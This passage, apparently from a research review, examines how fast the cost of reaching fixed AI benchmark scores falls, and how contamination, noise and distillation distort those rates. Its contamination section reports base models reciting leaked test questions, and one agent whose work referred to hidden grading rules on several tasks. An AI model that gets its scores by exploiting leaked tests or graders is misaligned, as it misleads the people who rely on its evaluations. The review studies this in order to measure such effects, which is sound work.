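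This comparison covers one score and one pair of models, so it can't establish a trend. Epoch AI puts the general rate of decline "very roughly" at 5× to 10× a year. It says its earlier study of list prices is not ideal evidence for that rate, because the study left out reasoning models and developers may have tuned their models to the tests.

### ARC-AGI and the choice of starting point

ARC-AGI is a series of tests built from visual puzzles that are new to the solver. ARC Prize, which runs the series, publishes a cost per task along with each score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that in December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the original test, using 172 times the computation of its low-compute setting. By July 2026 a DeepSeek model had scored 89.0% for 2 cents per task, according to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*.

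Estimates of what the o3 run cost differ by a factor of ten. Gundlach and colleagues give about $3,000 per task, and *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, a newsletter article, gives roughly $4,500. But Ord (2025) noticed in April 2025 that ARC Prize had raised its estimate for the low-compute setting from $20 to $200 per task. He inferred that the high-compute setting must have gone from $3,000 to $30,000. The choice of starting point leads to very different yearly rates over the 19 months:

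| Starting point in December 2024 | Cost per task | Fall to $0.02 | Annual reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 low-compute, first estimate | $20 | 1,000-fold | about 70× |
| o3 low-compute, revised estimate | $200 | 10,000-fold | about 300× |
| o3 high-compute, first estimate | $3,000 | 150,000-fold | about 1,600× |
| o3 high-compute, revised estimate | $30,000 | 1,500,000-fold | about 6,900× |

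The two high-compute rates exceed 900×, the top of Epoch AI's range. This is mainly because OpenAI used an enormous amount of computation to set a record, so a later model could show a large fall in cost just by using less. Developers have also had time since 2024 to train their models on similar puzzles, so the fall may not carry over to other reasoning tasks.

The comparison on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, starts from a system that was already cheap to run. ARC Prize runs a yearly competition on it with a computing budget of $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry of 2025 scored 24% at 20 cents per task. Nine months after that competition closed, DeepSeek's model scored 61.4% at 4 cents, a fivefold fall in cost, or about 9× a year. The comparison is rough because one figure is a computing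 cost and the other is based on a provider's prices, and the two systems faced different sets of hidden puzzles. Because the score also rose so much, 9× probably understates the fall in the cost of scoring 24%.

Competition entries have also improved quickly. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25%. A year earlier, the best score within the budget was 24%. If the same budget applied in 2026, entrants could get 91% for no more than about 42 cents per task.

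The software around a model can change the cost of completing a test as much as months of progress. ARC-AGI-3, the newest test in the series, puts models into unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) compares two programs for running the same model on the test, both at its highest reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,098 when the program let it carry forward only its own notes. It scored 98.6% at a cost of $17,332 when the program preserved its earlier reasoning between requests.

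More reasoning per move also lowered the first setup's total cost. At medium effort it scored only 38.6% and cost $48,090, because the model needed more moves to finish the games. A study that tests each model once, with one program and one effort setting, can therefore miss a much cheaper way to reach the same score.

### The rising cost of the best available model

The cost of a fixed score has fallen, but the cost of running whichever model holds the record has risen. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it rose between 3× and 18× a year on GPQA Diamond, AIME and SWE-bench Verified. The evidence is thin, with seven record-setting models on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other two tests, but the cost rose on all three.

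The price of inference can fall while the bill for running a record-setting model rises, if each improvement takes much more computation than the last. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the price of inference falls tenfold, but a gain of one percentage point takes 100 times as much inference, so the record-setting model costs ten times as much to run as its predecessor.

Some of the progress on benchmarks therefore comes from higher spending. Gundlach and colleagues estimated how fast scores rose with and without adjusting for benchmark cost. On GPQA Diamond, the logit of the score on the price-performance frontier rose by 1.30 a year without the adjustment and by 0.68 with it, so about half of the improvement accompanied more expensive runs. The difference was smaller on the other tests, with record scores improving 12% faster than cost-adjusted scores on SWE-bench Verified and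 14% faster on AIME. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers had improved their models for mathematics and software through further training, which doesn't directly add to the cost of each use.

The average cost of testing a model has also stayed level or increased. On SWE-bench Verified, the average has hardly changed, but a full run of some models now costs thousands of dollars. These costs make independent testing difficult for academic groups. They may also slow development, because companies have to run their models many times to train and evaluate them.

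### Will the burden last?

Ord argues that high costs per use will be a lasting feature of AI progress. He says that reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding correct answers, added only about 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models. Most of the improvement came from the long chains of thought that RL made possible, and those cost money every time someone uses the model. A company can spread the cost of training over more users, but each additional user adds to the cost of running the model.

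Ord then compares the gains from more inference with those from more reinforcement learning. A chart that OpenAI published with o1 shows AIME scores rising from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much inference computation. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, they rise only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, training alone would need 10,000 times as much computation to raise scores from 20% to 80%. Developers could afford such increases while reinforcement learning was a tiny share of training. Once reinforcement learning makes up half of the training cost, another tenfold increase in it multiplies the total by 5.5. In the scholarly version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord concludes that most further gains from this approach will require orders of magnitude more reasoning tokens and so make every use more expensive.

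Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied in February 2026. He agrees that new capabilities can be expensive at first but doubts that they stay expensive. Developers can cut costs by training small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones (distillation), or by training models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. New chips also make each operation cheaper. If a job cost $50,000 when a model could first do it, a tenfold yearly decline would bring the cost to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

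Denain also thinks Ord has little evidence on reinforcement learning. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its chart, and Ord had to read the slopes from a few points. Better training methods can change those slopes. In one experiment, at a much smaller scale than o1, a newer algorithm had more than twice the slope of an older one.

Denain names several weak points in his own case. Models may need some minimum size to act reliably on complex tasks, however well developers distill them. Heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. If so, the cost of a fixed score falls faster than the cost of equally good work outside the test.

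Ord and Denain disagree less than it appears, because Ord focuses mainly on what a capability costs when it is new and Denain on what it costs later. Suppose the cost of the newest capability rises by a factor g each year, while the cost of a given capability falls by a factor R. For a customer with a fixed budget, each year's new capabilities then take ln g ÷ ln R years longer to become affordable than the previous year's. With g = 3 and R = 5, this is 0.68 years, so affordable capability advances at 1 ÷ 1.68, or about 60%, of the pace of the best models. With g = 18, it advances at only 36% of that pace. The GPQA Diamond result, where adjusting for cost roughly halved the rate of progress, falls within this range. Each capability becomes cheap, as Denain expects, but customers with fixed budgets fall further behind the best models.

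Budgets can rise, however, because customers will pay more for AI that can do longer jobs. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) therefore compares the cost of AI with the human working time it replaces. Ord uses data from METR, an organization that measures how long a software task AI can complete. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Ord uses a METR chart to find the spending needed to reach each time horizon, then divides that spending by the horizon to get an hourly cost.

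The models' lowest hourly costs ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3. At its full time horizon of 1.5 hours, o3 cost $350 an hour, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord calls moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He notes that the chart covers few models and that METR estimated the costs of some OpenAI models from o1's unusually high price.

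Ord's method probably also makes the hourly figures too high. A model's time horizon depends partly on its successes at tasks much longer than the horizon. The spending limit has to be large enough for those long tasks, but Ord divides it by the shorter horizon. For example, GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but under this method it needs a limit of over $10 to reach a time horizon in that range.

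METR's data on individual runs show no upward trend in cost relative to human labor. Recent leading models completed tasks near their time horizons for about 3% of what a person would cost. This figure covers only successful runs, which are likely to be cheaper, though including failures makes little difference for most models. Time horizons doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, both without a spending limit and with limits as low as 1/32 of the human cost. On these software tasks, the cost per task rose mainly because the tasks became longer. Longer tasks can't explain the rise on GPQA Diamond, where every model answers the same questions.

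## How the rate depends on the capability level and the test chosen

In Epoch AI's 21 price series, prices fall by between 9× and 900× a year. Epoch AI calculated every series from the same data with the same fitting procedure, so differences in method can't explain this range. The series differ only in the test, the score to reach and the period. Epoch AI published the fitted price at every point, so readers can recalculate each rate.

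### The two ends of the range

The 900× series, for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, contains only four models. At the other end, GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on MMLU and HumanEval give almost the same rate, so either could be the source of the 9× figure:

| Score to reach | Fitted price at start and end | Total fall | Days | Annual reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond (53%) | $11.09 to $0.21 | 52.8-fold | 214 | 870× |
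| GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU (68%) | $2.59 to $0.08 | 32.4-fold | 577 | 9.0× |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo on HumanEval (71%) | $2.42 to $0.09 | 26.9-fold | 549 | 8.9× |

For GPT-4o, a 52.8-fold price drop over 214 days is equivalent to about 870-fold per year, which Epoch AI evidently rounded to 900. The two slow series are effectively tied, since rounding in the final price alone could change either rate by as much as 0.4.

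The total price falls differ much less than the yearly rates. The price fell 53-fold in the GPT-4o series and 27-fold in the HumanEval series. Both series end on the same day with Phi 4 at $0.12. If the 53-fold fall had taken as long as the 27-fold one, its rate would have been 14× a year instead of 870×. Most of the hundredfold gap between the top and bottom of Epoch AI's range therefore comes from the different lengths of time the falls took.

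A single release, Phi 4, also accounts for most of the decline in the GPT-4o series (70% on a logarithmic scale). The lowest qualifying price fell from $7.50 to $2.19 between May and September 2024, a rate of about 29× a year. Phi 4 then lowered it to $0.12 within 80 days.

### GPT-4's scores on five tests

Even with the same reference model, the rate depends on the test. These rates for GPT-4's level are calculated from Epoch AI's rounded figures:

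| Test | GPT-4's score | Last model in the series | Rate from the fitted line | Rate from the first and last actual prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86% | Gemini 2.0 Flash, February 2025 | 16× | 17× |
| HumanEval | 67% | Llama 3.1 8B, July 2024 | 36× | 78× |
| GPQA Diamond | 33% | Phi 4, December 2024 | 41× | 27× |
| MATH, hardest level (June 2023 version of GPT-4) | 23% | Phi 4, December 2024 | 72× | 46× |
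| Chatbot Arena | 1,186 points | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, October 2024 | 77× | 56× |

Prices fall most slowly for MMLU by either method. The order of the other tests is not reliable, because HumanEval is second slowest by the fitted line and fastest by the actual prices.

The price of matching GPT-4 depended on the test. On July 23, 2024, the cheapest model that matched it on HumanEval cost $0.10 per million tokens. The cheapest match cost $0.13 on GPQA Diamond, the hardest MATH problems and Chatbot Arena, but $2.19 on MMLU, about 22 times as much as on HumanEval. The $0.10 model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored exactly the same as GPT-4 on HumanEval but only 71% on MMLU, 15 points below GPT-4.

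"GPT-4 level" is also a much lower standard on some tests than on others. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from an older and generally weaker family, scored 71% on HumanEval, four points more than GPT-4. The price of "GPT-4-level" coding therefore fell from $37.50 to $3.25 in three months, although the cheaper model did not match GPT-4 overall.

The cost of reaching a given MMLU score may fall more slowly because stored facts help on the test, and small models have less room for them. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Phi 4, which has 14 billion parameters, scored 84.8% on MMLU, just short of GPT-4's level. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it scored 3.0%, compared with GPT-4o's 39.4%. Among the cheap models in Epoch AI's data, only Gemini 2.0 Flash reached GPT-4's score on MMLU, almost two years after GPT-4 came out.

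### Faster falls at higher scores

Within most tests, the price of reaching a stronger model's score fell faster. Again calculated from Epoch AI's rounded figures:

| Reference model | Start of the series | Starting price | Annual reduction factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March or June 2023 | $2.00 or $3.25 | MMLU 9×, HumanEval 9×, Chatbot Arena 10×, MATH-500 18× |
| GPT-4 | March or June 2023 | $37.50 | 16× to 77×, as above |
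| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $15.00 | MMLU 36×, GPQA Diamond 47×, hardest MATH about 160×, MATH-500 about 180×, Chatbot Arena about 240× |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $7.50 | Chatbot Arena about 180×, both MATH tests about 650×, GPQA Diamond about 870× |

Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern in the cost of running GPQA Diamond. The cost fell fastest in their highest score band, at 31× a year, and slowest in the lowest, at 1.7×. They could not fit a trend well to the band from 40% to 60%, where the cost dropped suddenly. The cost of open-weight models in that band did not drop this way, so the researchers suspect that competition forced down the prices of closed models.

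The 1.7× figure probably understates what buyers of low-scoring models gained, because each band excludes models that score above its upper limit. Suppose the cheapest model scoring between 20% and 40% costs $1 to run through the test, and a new model scores 65% for 20 cents. Anyone content with 30% can now pay a fifth as much, but the band's trend doesn't change because the new model is outside it. Epoch AI counts any model at or above the threshold, so its series would include the price drop. This may be one reason its slowest rate is 9× rather than 1.7×.

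Estimates for nearly the same capability level can also differ. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) tracks the prices of models that outperform GPT-3.5 and finds that they halve about every 2.6 months, which means they fall about 24× a year. In Epoch AI's data, the price of matching GPT-3.5's score on MMLU falls 16× a year, and the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's score, which is only three points higher, falls 9× a year.

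### Why higher levels seem to get cheaper faster

The most extreme rates occur at higher scores because models reached those scores more recently, leaving a shorter price history. GPT-4 Turbo scored 50% on GPQA Diamond and GPT-4o scored 53%, a difference of about one standard error, but the price of reaching 50% fell 47× a year while the price of reaching 53% fell 870× a year. This gap comes from the starting dates of the two series. They contain mostly the same models, but the 50% series starts six months earlier, with GPT-4 Turbo. Without that model, the fitted rate for 50% rises from 47× to about 920× a year.

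Epoch AI's selection rule makes every series end on a price cut, which also overstates the rate more in short series. Based on the first and last actual prices, the price of GPT-4o's level fell at about 1,160× a year up to Phi 4's release. No cheaper model reached the required 53% in the eight weeks between that release and the end of the data, and counting those weeks reduces the rate to 280×. The series for GPT-3's level on MMLU covers almost three years, so eight extra weeks would lower its rate only from 10.5× to 9.4×.

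Such short-term rates are a poor guide to the longer trend, as an example from Gundlach and colleagues shows. On their mathematics test, models with a $0.10 budget scored about as high as models with a $1.00 budget had three months earlier. If the cost kept falling tenfold every three months, it would fall by a factor of 10,000 in a year, but their regression over the whole period gives a factor of 11.7 a year.

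High launch prices explain another part of the pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 both entered Epoch AI's data in March 2023, at $2.00 and $37.50 respectively. On Chatbot Arena, both series end with Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B at $0.07. The two series cover almost the same period, so the difference between price declines of 10× and 77× a year comes from GPT-4's higher starting price. However, launch prices can't explain why the price of GPT-4o's level of performance fell faster than the price of GPT-4's on every test, because GPT-4o launched at a fifth of GPT-4's price. The shorter period is a better explanation.

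All 21 series end at similar prices, between $0.07 and $0.18 per million tokens, whether the target score was GPT-3's or Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The prices of the smallest models on sale seem to have set a minimum, and by late 2024 those models met nearly every threshold.

Because the price floor is nearly the same everywhere, the rate depends mainly on how much the reference model cost and how recently it came out. The floor can hide progress at low capability levels, because a model that barely matches GPT-3 might be very cheap to run, but nobody has much reason to sell one. The last model in the GPT-3 series scored 75% on MMLU, though it needed only 43.9% to qualify. The floor isn't permanent. The one-cent models that Du found in 2026 are priced well below it, though a low price alone doesn't show which of the old thresholds they meet.

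Distilling large models into small ones could also make recent capabilities cheaper quickly. The 900× series includes something close to this. It begins with GPT-4o and ends with Phi 4, which Abdin and colleagues trained largely on text generated by other models, and they describe GPT-4o as its teacher. They argue that the method goes beyond distillation because Phi 4 beat GPT-4o on GPQA, with 56.1% against 50.6%. But distillation could make weaker capabilities cheaper too, so it would lower the cost of high scores faster only if the models that achieve low scores are already about as small as they can usefully be.

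Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the faster fall in their highest band may be due to distillation and to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Among open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, conventional models were the most cost-efficient at the lowest scores, but mixture-of-experts models became increasingly cost-efficient at higher scores. Gundlach and colleagues think each expert may need to be a minimum size, which would prevent very small models from benefiting from the design. They also warn that the mixture-of-experts models in their data were often newer and may have had other improvements.

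Price data can't separate these technical causes, because developers seldom disclose how they trained a model, what it costs them to run or what profit they make. But shrinking margins on closed models can't fully explain why prices fell faster in the higher bands, because the same happened among open-weight models alone. Longer answers from the cheaper models don't appear to explain it either. Epoch AI compared price per token with the cost of the whole test in six of its trends and found similar declines. The largest difference was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's level on GPQA Diamond, where the cost of the test fell 200× a year and the price per token fell 400×.

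### A matching score is not a matching model

Phi 4 was a cheaper substitute for GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, but not in general. Abdin and colleagues compare the two models on 13 tests, and Phi 4 scored higher only on GPQA and MATH. It scored 63.0% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, where GPT-4o scored 84.8%. On LiveBench, whose organizers regularly add new questions, Phi 4 scored 47.6% and GPT-4o scored 57.6%.

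The opposite error occurs at low thresholds, which cheap models often exceed by a wide margin. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 23% of the hardest MATH problems, and the series for that level ends with Phi 4, which solved 65%. The annual reduction factor reflects the fall in price but not the near tripling of the score. These rates therefore understate quality-adjusted progress on the tested skill, even if the cheaper model is worse at other things.

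Random variation in scores makes cheap models look better than they are. Suppose five cheap models each have a true score three points below a threshold, and the test has a standard error of three points, about the same as GPQA Diamond's. Each model has a 16% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 58%, and one is enough to set a new lowest price. As developers release more cheap models, a lucky pass becomes more likely.

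Scores on small tests are noisier. On the AIME, one more correct answer out of 30 adds 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each on three mathematics tests, changing only the random seed. The scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points and varied most on the two smallest tests. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of training methods for small reasoning models, a three-point gain from a single run is usually noise.

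### Contamination

Contamination means test questions have entered a model's training data, so it can answer some of them from memory. This distorts a price series only if it raises the cheap model's score more than the reference model's. The cheap model is nearly always newer, so its developer has had more time to collect the questions or train for similar ones. Epoch AI thinks developers have used their knowledge of benchmarks in training more often since 2024, which is also when the fastest price declines it measured began.

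Some of the tests in Epoch AI's study have certainly leaked. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) checks 513 MMLU questions, classifies 13.8% as contaminated, and estimates that contamination raises scores by 3.0 to 5.4 points, depending on the subject. In a separate experiment on 100 questions, replacing the original wording with indirect references lowered the accuracy of six models by an average of 7.0 points overall and 19.8 points in law and in ethics. Indirect wording may also make a question harder, so memorization may not explain the whole drop.

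A more direct test is to see whether a model can recite questions it has not been shown. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) applies this test to four open base models, which are models before the training that turns them into assistants. Each model received a few solved examples and one new question, and then kept writing after its answer. A test question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete text and the reference answer:

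| Base model | HumanEval | MMLU | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average score on 20 tests | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | under 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | under 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 6.9% | 34.6% | 0% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

The adjusted averages may be too low, because a model might have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them. The recitation test can also miss contamination, since a model may have learned from a question it can't repeat word for word. Still, the results differ greatly between developers, with DeepSeek's low-cost model keeping almost all of its score and ERNIE dropping from first place to last. DeepSeek's result shows that strong scores from cheap models don't have to come from leaked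 questions. But a price series uses the cheapest model that passes, so a single contaminated model can produce a false price drop.

These models are from 2026, and their leaks don't prove that the cheap models in Epoch AI's 2023–2025 series were contaminated. The evidence suggests that Phi 4 was not. Abdin and colleagues tested it on the November 2024 AMC competitions, American school mathematics contests held after they had collected all the training data, and it scored higher than much larger models. Its mathematical ability was therefore real, although its factual recall and instruction-following lagged far behind GPT-4o's.

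The same amount of contamination inflates the yearly rate more in a short series than in a long one. Suppose contamination lets a cheap model reach the required score six months before an uncontaminated model could at the same price. For GPT-4o's level on GPQA Diamond, correcting for those six months would reduce the rate from 1,160× to 45×, using the first and last actual prices. For GPT-3's level on MMLU, the rate would fall only from 10.5× to 7.4×. If contamination grew over time, however, it would keep inflating the rate even in a long series.

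Benchleaking shows signs of growth in at least one model family. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also compares two Kimi models on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an AI agent carries out on a computer's command line. On 9 of 63 tasks, the text Kimi K3.1 Pro wrote while working referred to grading rules that appeared only in the hidden tests. This happened on 1 of 63 tasks with the earlier Kimi K3. The exact counts are uncertain because an automatic judge identified these cases and a model can sometimes guess a sensible rule.

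### Small models on fresh questions

Tests on new questions show both inflated scores and real progress. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested models on problems from mathematics competitions soon after each one took place. They also compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, using human results to adjust for differences in difficulty. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 problems than expected from their 2025 results, and one 32-billion-parameter model scored about 40 points higher. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent competition.

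But some cheap models also did well on the 2025 problems. Over four competitions, xAI's Grok 4 Fast averaged 90.6% at a cost of $0.18 per competition, while the larger Grok 4 averaged 90.4% at $7.56, 42 times as much. GPT OSS 20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, averaged 80.4% for $0.22. These models came out after the competitions, so they could have seen the problems in training. On recent problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles, Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4 both solved 47.5%, though Grok 4 Fast cost about a twentieth as much. The margin of error on that score is about 11 points because there were only 20 problems, but nothing suggests that the cheap model did well in the competitions only because it had seen the problems.

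The training method seems to matter more than size alone. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that small models trained by reinforcement learning scored markedly lower on the 2025 AIME than on the older one. The drop was smaller for small models trained on worked solutions, including solutions written by a larger model. This is evidence that not all distilled models are brittle.

*OpenThoughts* (2025) reports that the results of distilled reasoning models fluctuated strongly between versions of a simple problem that differed in details but had the same structure. These models still did better on average than models without reasoning training, and those with about 32 billion parameters clearly outperformed even the largest models without it. A distilled model can therefore match a bigger model's average score but be less reliable on any particular request. A customer who has to check every answer,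 or run the model several times, saves less than the price suggests.

Brittleness also appears in larger models and in programming. MaxxBench takes 89 familiar programming tasks and changes their requirements or starting code. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison and found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the changed tasks may simply be harder. If the drop is similar for cheap and expensive models, it is better evidence about how well benchmarks predict useful work than about how fast prices are falling.

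*Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) compares cheap and expensive models more directly. On its questions, closed models were more accurate than open-weight models with equal scores on established tests, especially when the questions included images. The established tests therefore overstated both the open-weight models' abilities and their cost advantage. But at the same evaluation cost, open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 still did better than the leading closed ones.

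Fresh questions are hard to use for measuring price trends, because a price series needs the same test for several years and a public test doesn't stay fresh that long. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper on MathArena, reports that the project had already retired many of the tests it introduced over the previous year, because models had solved nearly all the problems or might have seen them before. The retired tests included the 2025 Putnam competition and the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad.

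One way around this is to keep the same measurement but apply it to new material. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) tested 80 base models on how well they predict newly published text. A model that gives higher probabilities to the words that follow could compress the text into fewer bits, so the score is the compressed size as a percentage of the original, and lower is better. The July 2026 test used 7,000 samples of fiction, news, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and code. Models that compressed technical text well also tended to score well on MMLU, which suggests that MMLU still measures some real ability despite its leaked questions.

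Small models have improved unevenly on this test. Llama 3.1 8B, from July 2024, averages 6.81% on the five kinds of scientific paper. Qwen3.5-4B, a 2026 model with about half as many parameters, averages 6.79% and is also ahead on code. On fiction, news and encyclopedia articles, Llama has the best average of the seven models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in the main results, even though it is among the oldest. It averages 8.25% on those texts, compared with 8.75% for Qwen3.5-9B. The test measures prediction rather than problem-solving, and it leaves out everything that base models gain from later training. But these results fit the slow fall in the price of GPT-4's MMLU score. Developers have found ways to fit more science and programming ability into a small model, but they have made much less progress on general knowledge.

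## Evidence measured in computation rather than dollars

When a smaller model reaches an old score, each token it writes takes less arithmetic. But the price of a task can also fall when the arithmetic stays the same:

price = FLOP per task × cost per FLOP ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Suppose a provider keeps running the same model and its answers stay the same length. If the cost per FLOP falls by a factor of 1.49 within a year and the provider's margin shrinks from 50% to 25%, the price falls by a factor of 1.49 × 0.75 ÷ 0.50, or about 2.2. Each answer still takes the same amount of computation, so a legal cap on FLOP/s would permit no more work than before.

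According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, after inflation. It hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Cheaper chips can therefore explain almost none of a price decline over a year or two, or a factor of about two, depending on the dates compared.

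### Counting the operations in a task

Computation per task is roughly 2 × active parameters × tokens, because each active parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition for every input and output token. *AVIS* (2026), a paper on models that handle images and text, similarly derives that total FLOP is roughly the number of context and generated tokens times a constant for the model.

That constant is an average, because attention, the step that relates each new token to the earlier ones, takes more work as the text gets longer. In the standard design, attention adds about 4 × layers × width × context length FLOP per token, where width is the number of values the model uses to represent a token. A model with 40 layers and a width of 4,096 has about 8 billion parameters, so the formula gives 16 billion FLOP per token. Attention adds another 16 billion per token once the text is about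 24,000 tokens long. It adds an average of 8 billion per token over a whole answer of that length, so the formula misses a third of the work. The error matters most for reasoning models, which write the longest answers.

The formula also leaves out failed attempts. Dividing by the success rate roughly corrects for them, as in cost-of-pass. The small Qwen3.5 model in *OckBench* used 2.4 times as much computation per problem as the large one, but 7.4 times as much per correct answer.

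A FLOP count also gives every operation the same weight, so a provider that switches from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic lowers its costs without lowering the count.

### An estimate from open-weight prices

Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts, so Gundlach and colleagues start from prices instead. They keep only open-weight models, reasoning that companies competing to host the same model can't charge much more than the cost of running it. They then divide the factor by which benchmark cost falls each year by the factor for hardware cost, which they put at 1.43×. They call the result algorithmic progress, a term that covers better training data and distillation as well as better algorithms.

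| Test | Open-weight models included | Before hardware adjustment | After adjustment | 90% interval after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Price-performance frontier | 4.6× | 3.2× | 1.5× to 6.8× |
| GPQA Diamond | All | 1.2× | 0.85× | 0.4× to 1.7× |
| AIME | Price-performance frontier | 4.7× | 3.3× | 1.4× to 7.9× |
| AIME | All | 2.7× | 1.9× | 1.0× to 3.6× |

The choice of hardware rate changes the estimates little. If the 30% trend is a gain in performance per dollar, as the title of its source suggests, the divisor should be 1.3, which would make the frontier estimates 3.5× and 3.6×. With Epoch AI's newer figure of 1.49, both would be 3.1×.

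The choice of models affects the estimate far more. The GPQA Diamond estimate is 3.2× when the sample is restricted to the frontier but, with no other change, 0.85× when all open-weight models are included. Taken literally, 0.85× means that a given score needed slightly more computation each year, but the interval is wide enough to allow a modest gain or a substantial loss in efficiency, so the data show no clear change. The frontier figure is still the better guide to what is possible, but the restriction steepens the trend, and the wider sample of GPQA Diamond results does not confirm that trend.

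Gundlach and colleagues also estimate how much of the overall price decline came from competition, by comparing closed models with open-weight ones. Dividing the rates for the whole frontier by the open-weight rates gives about 1.15× a year on GPQA Diamond and 2.5× on AIME. The AIME figure may instead reflect faster technical progress in mathematics by developers of closed models, in which case the open-weight estimate of 3.3× is too low for the best models overall.

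### Do open-weight prices track cost?

Prices well above cost don't necessarily distort the trend. If hosts always charged twice their costs, prices would fall at the same yearly rate as costs. The estimate is wrong only if the ratio of price to computation changes over time, which could happen in several ways.

Hosts run a model more cheaply when they process many requests together, or batch them. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) found that a data-center chip got 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per unit of energy when it handled 64 requests at once instead of one. Each request takes the same arithmetic either way, so growing demand could have made open-weight models cheaper to serve, by filling larger batches, with no saving in FLOP. If fuller batches halved hosts' costs over the 19 months of price data, the GPQA Diamond estimate would drop from 3.2×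 to about 2.1× a year.

Speed has a similar effect, since quick answers require smaller batches. In an earlier blog post on the same question, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues report that prices for the same open-weight model vary considerably between hosts, and that the model's developer often charges much more than others. They use the lowest price to limit the influence of hosts that charge extra for speed or reputation. In reply to a reader, they agreed that many hosts probably still set their prices with fast responses in mind.

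Some technical improvements also cut costs without cutting FLOP. The post names lower-precision arithmetic and better scheduling. Another example is speculative sampling, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. This uses hardware more efficiently but raises the FLOP count, because the work on rejected drafts is wasted. The 3× estimate includes all such savings, so it is more likely to overstate the fall in FLOP than to understate it.

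The earlier post avoids the hardware adjustment by comparing the prices of old and new models in mid-2025, when hosts were running all of them on current chips. A regression on scores from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, gave a decline of 3× to 4× a year for open-weight models. Following the cheapest model within bands of similar scores gave 7× to 28×, with an average of about 12×. These are prices per token, so they don't reflect any growth in the length of answers. An old model with few remaining users may also be expensive because its host can't fill its batches, which would make the decline look steeper.

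*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) fairly describes the hardware-adjusted figure as "not an ideal estimate" of inference efficiency, because it rests on two benchmarks, few open models and a short period. The assumption about prices is reasonable for a rough figure, but not for distinguishing between 2× and 4× a year.

### The parameters needed for a given score

For open-weight models, researchers can count parameters directly. *Densing Law of LLMs* does this with a measure called capability density:

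density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score ÷ parameters the model actually has

If a model with 2 billion parameters scores as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model would, its density is 3. The reference models are hypothetical at most sizes, so the researchers estimated their scores in three steps:

1. They trained small models of six sizes, from 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters, on varying amounts of text. They then fitted the equation L = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β), where L measures how poorly a model predicts the correct answers, N is its number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
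2. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating L to test scores. The small models scored little better than guessing, so this step used stronger models from the MiniCPM-3 family.
3. For each model under study, they read both curves backwards from its score to a parameter count, with D fixed at one trillion tokens.

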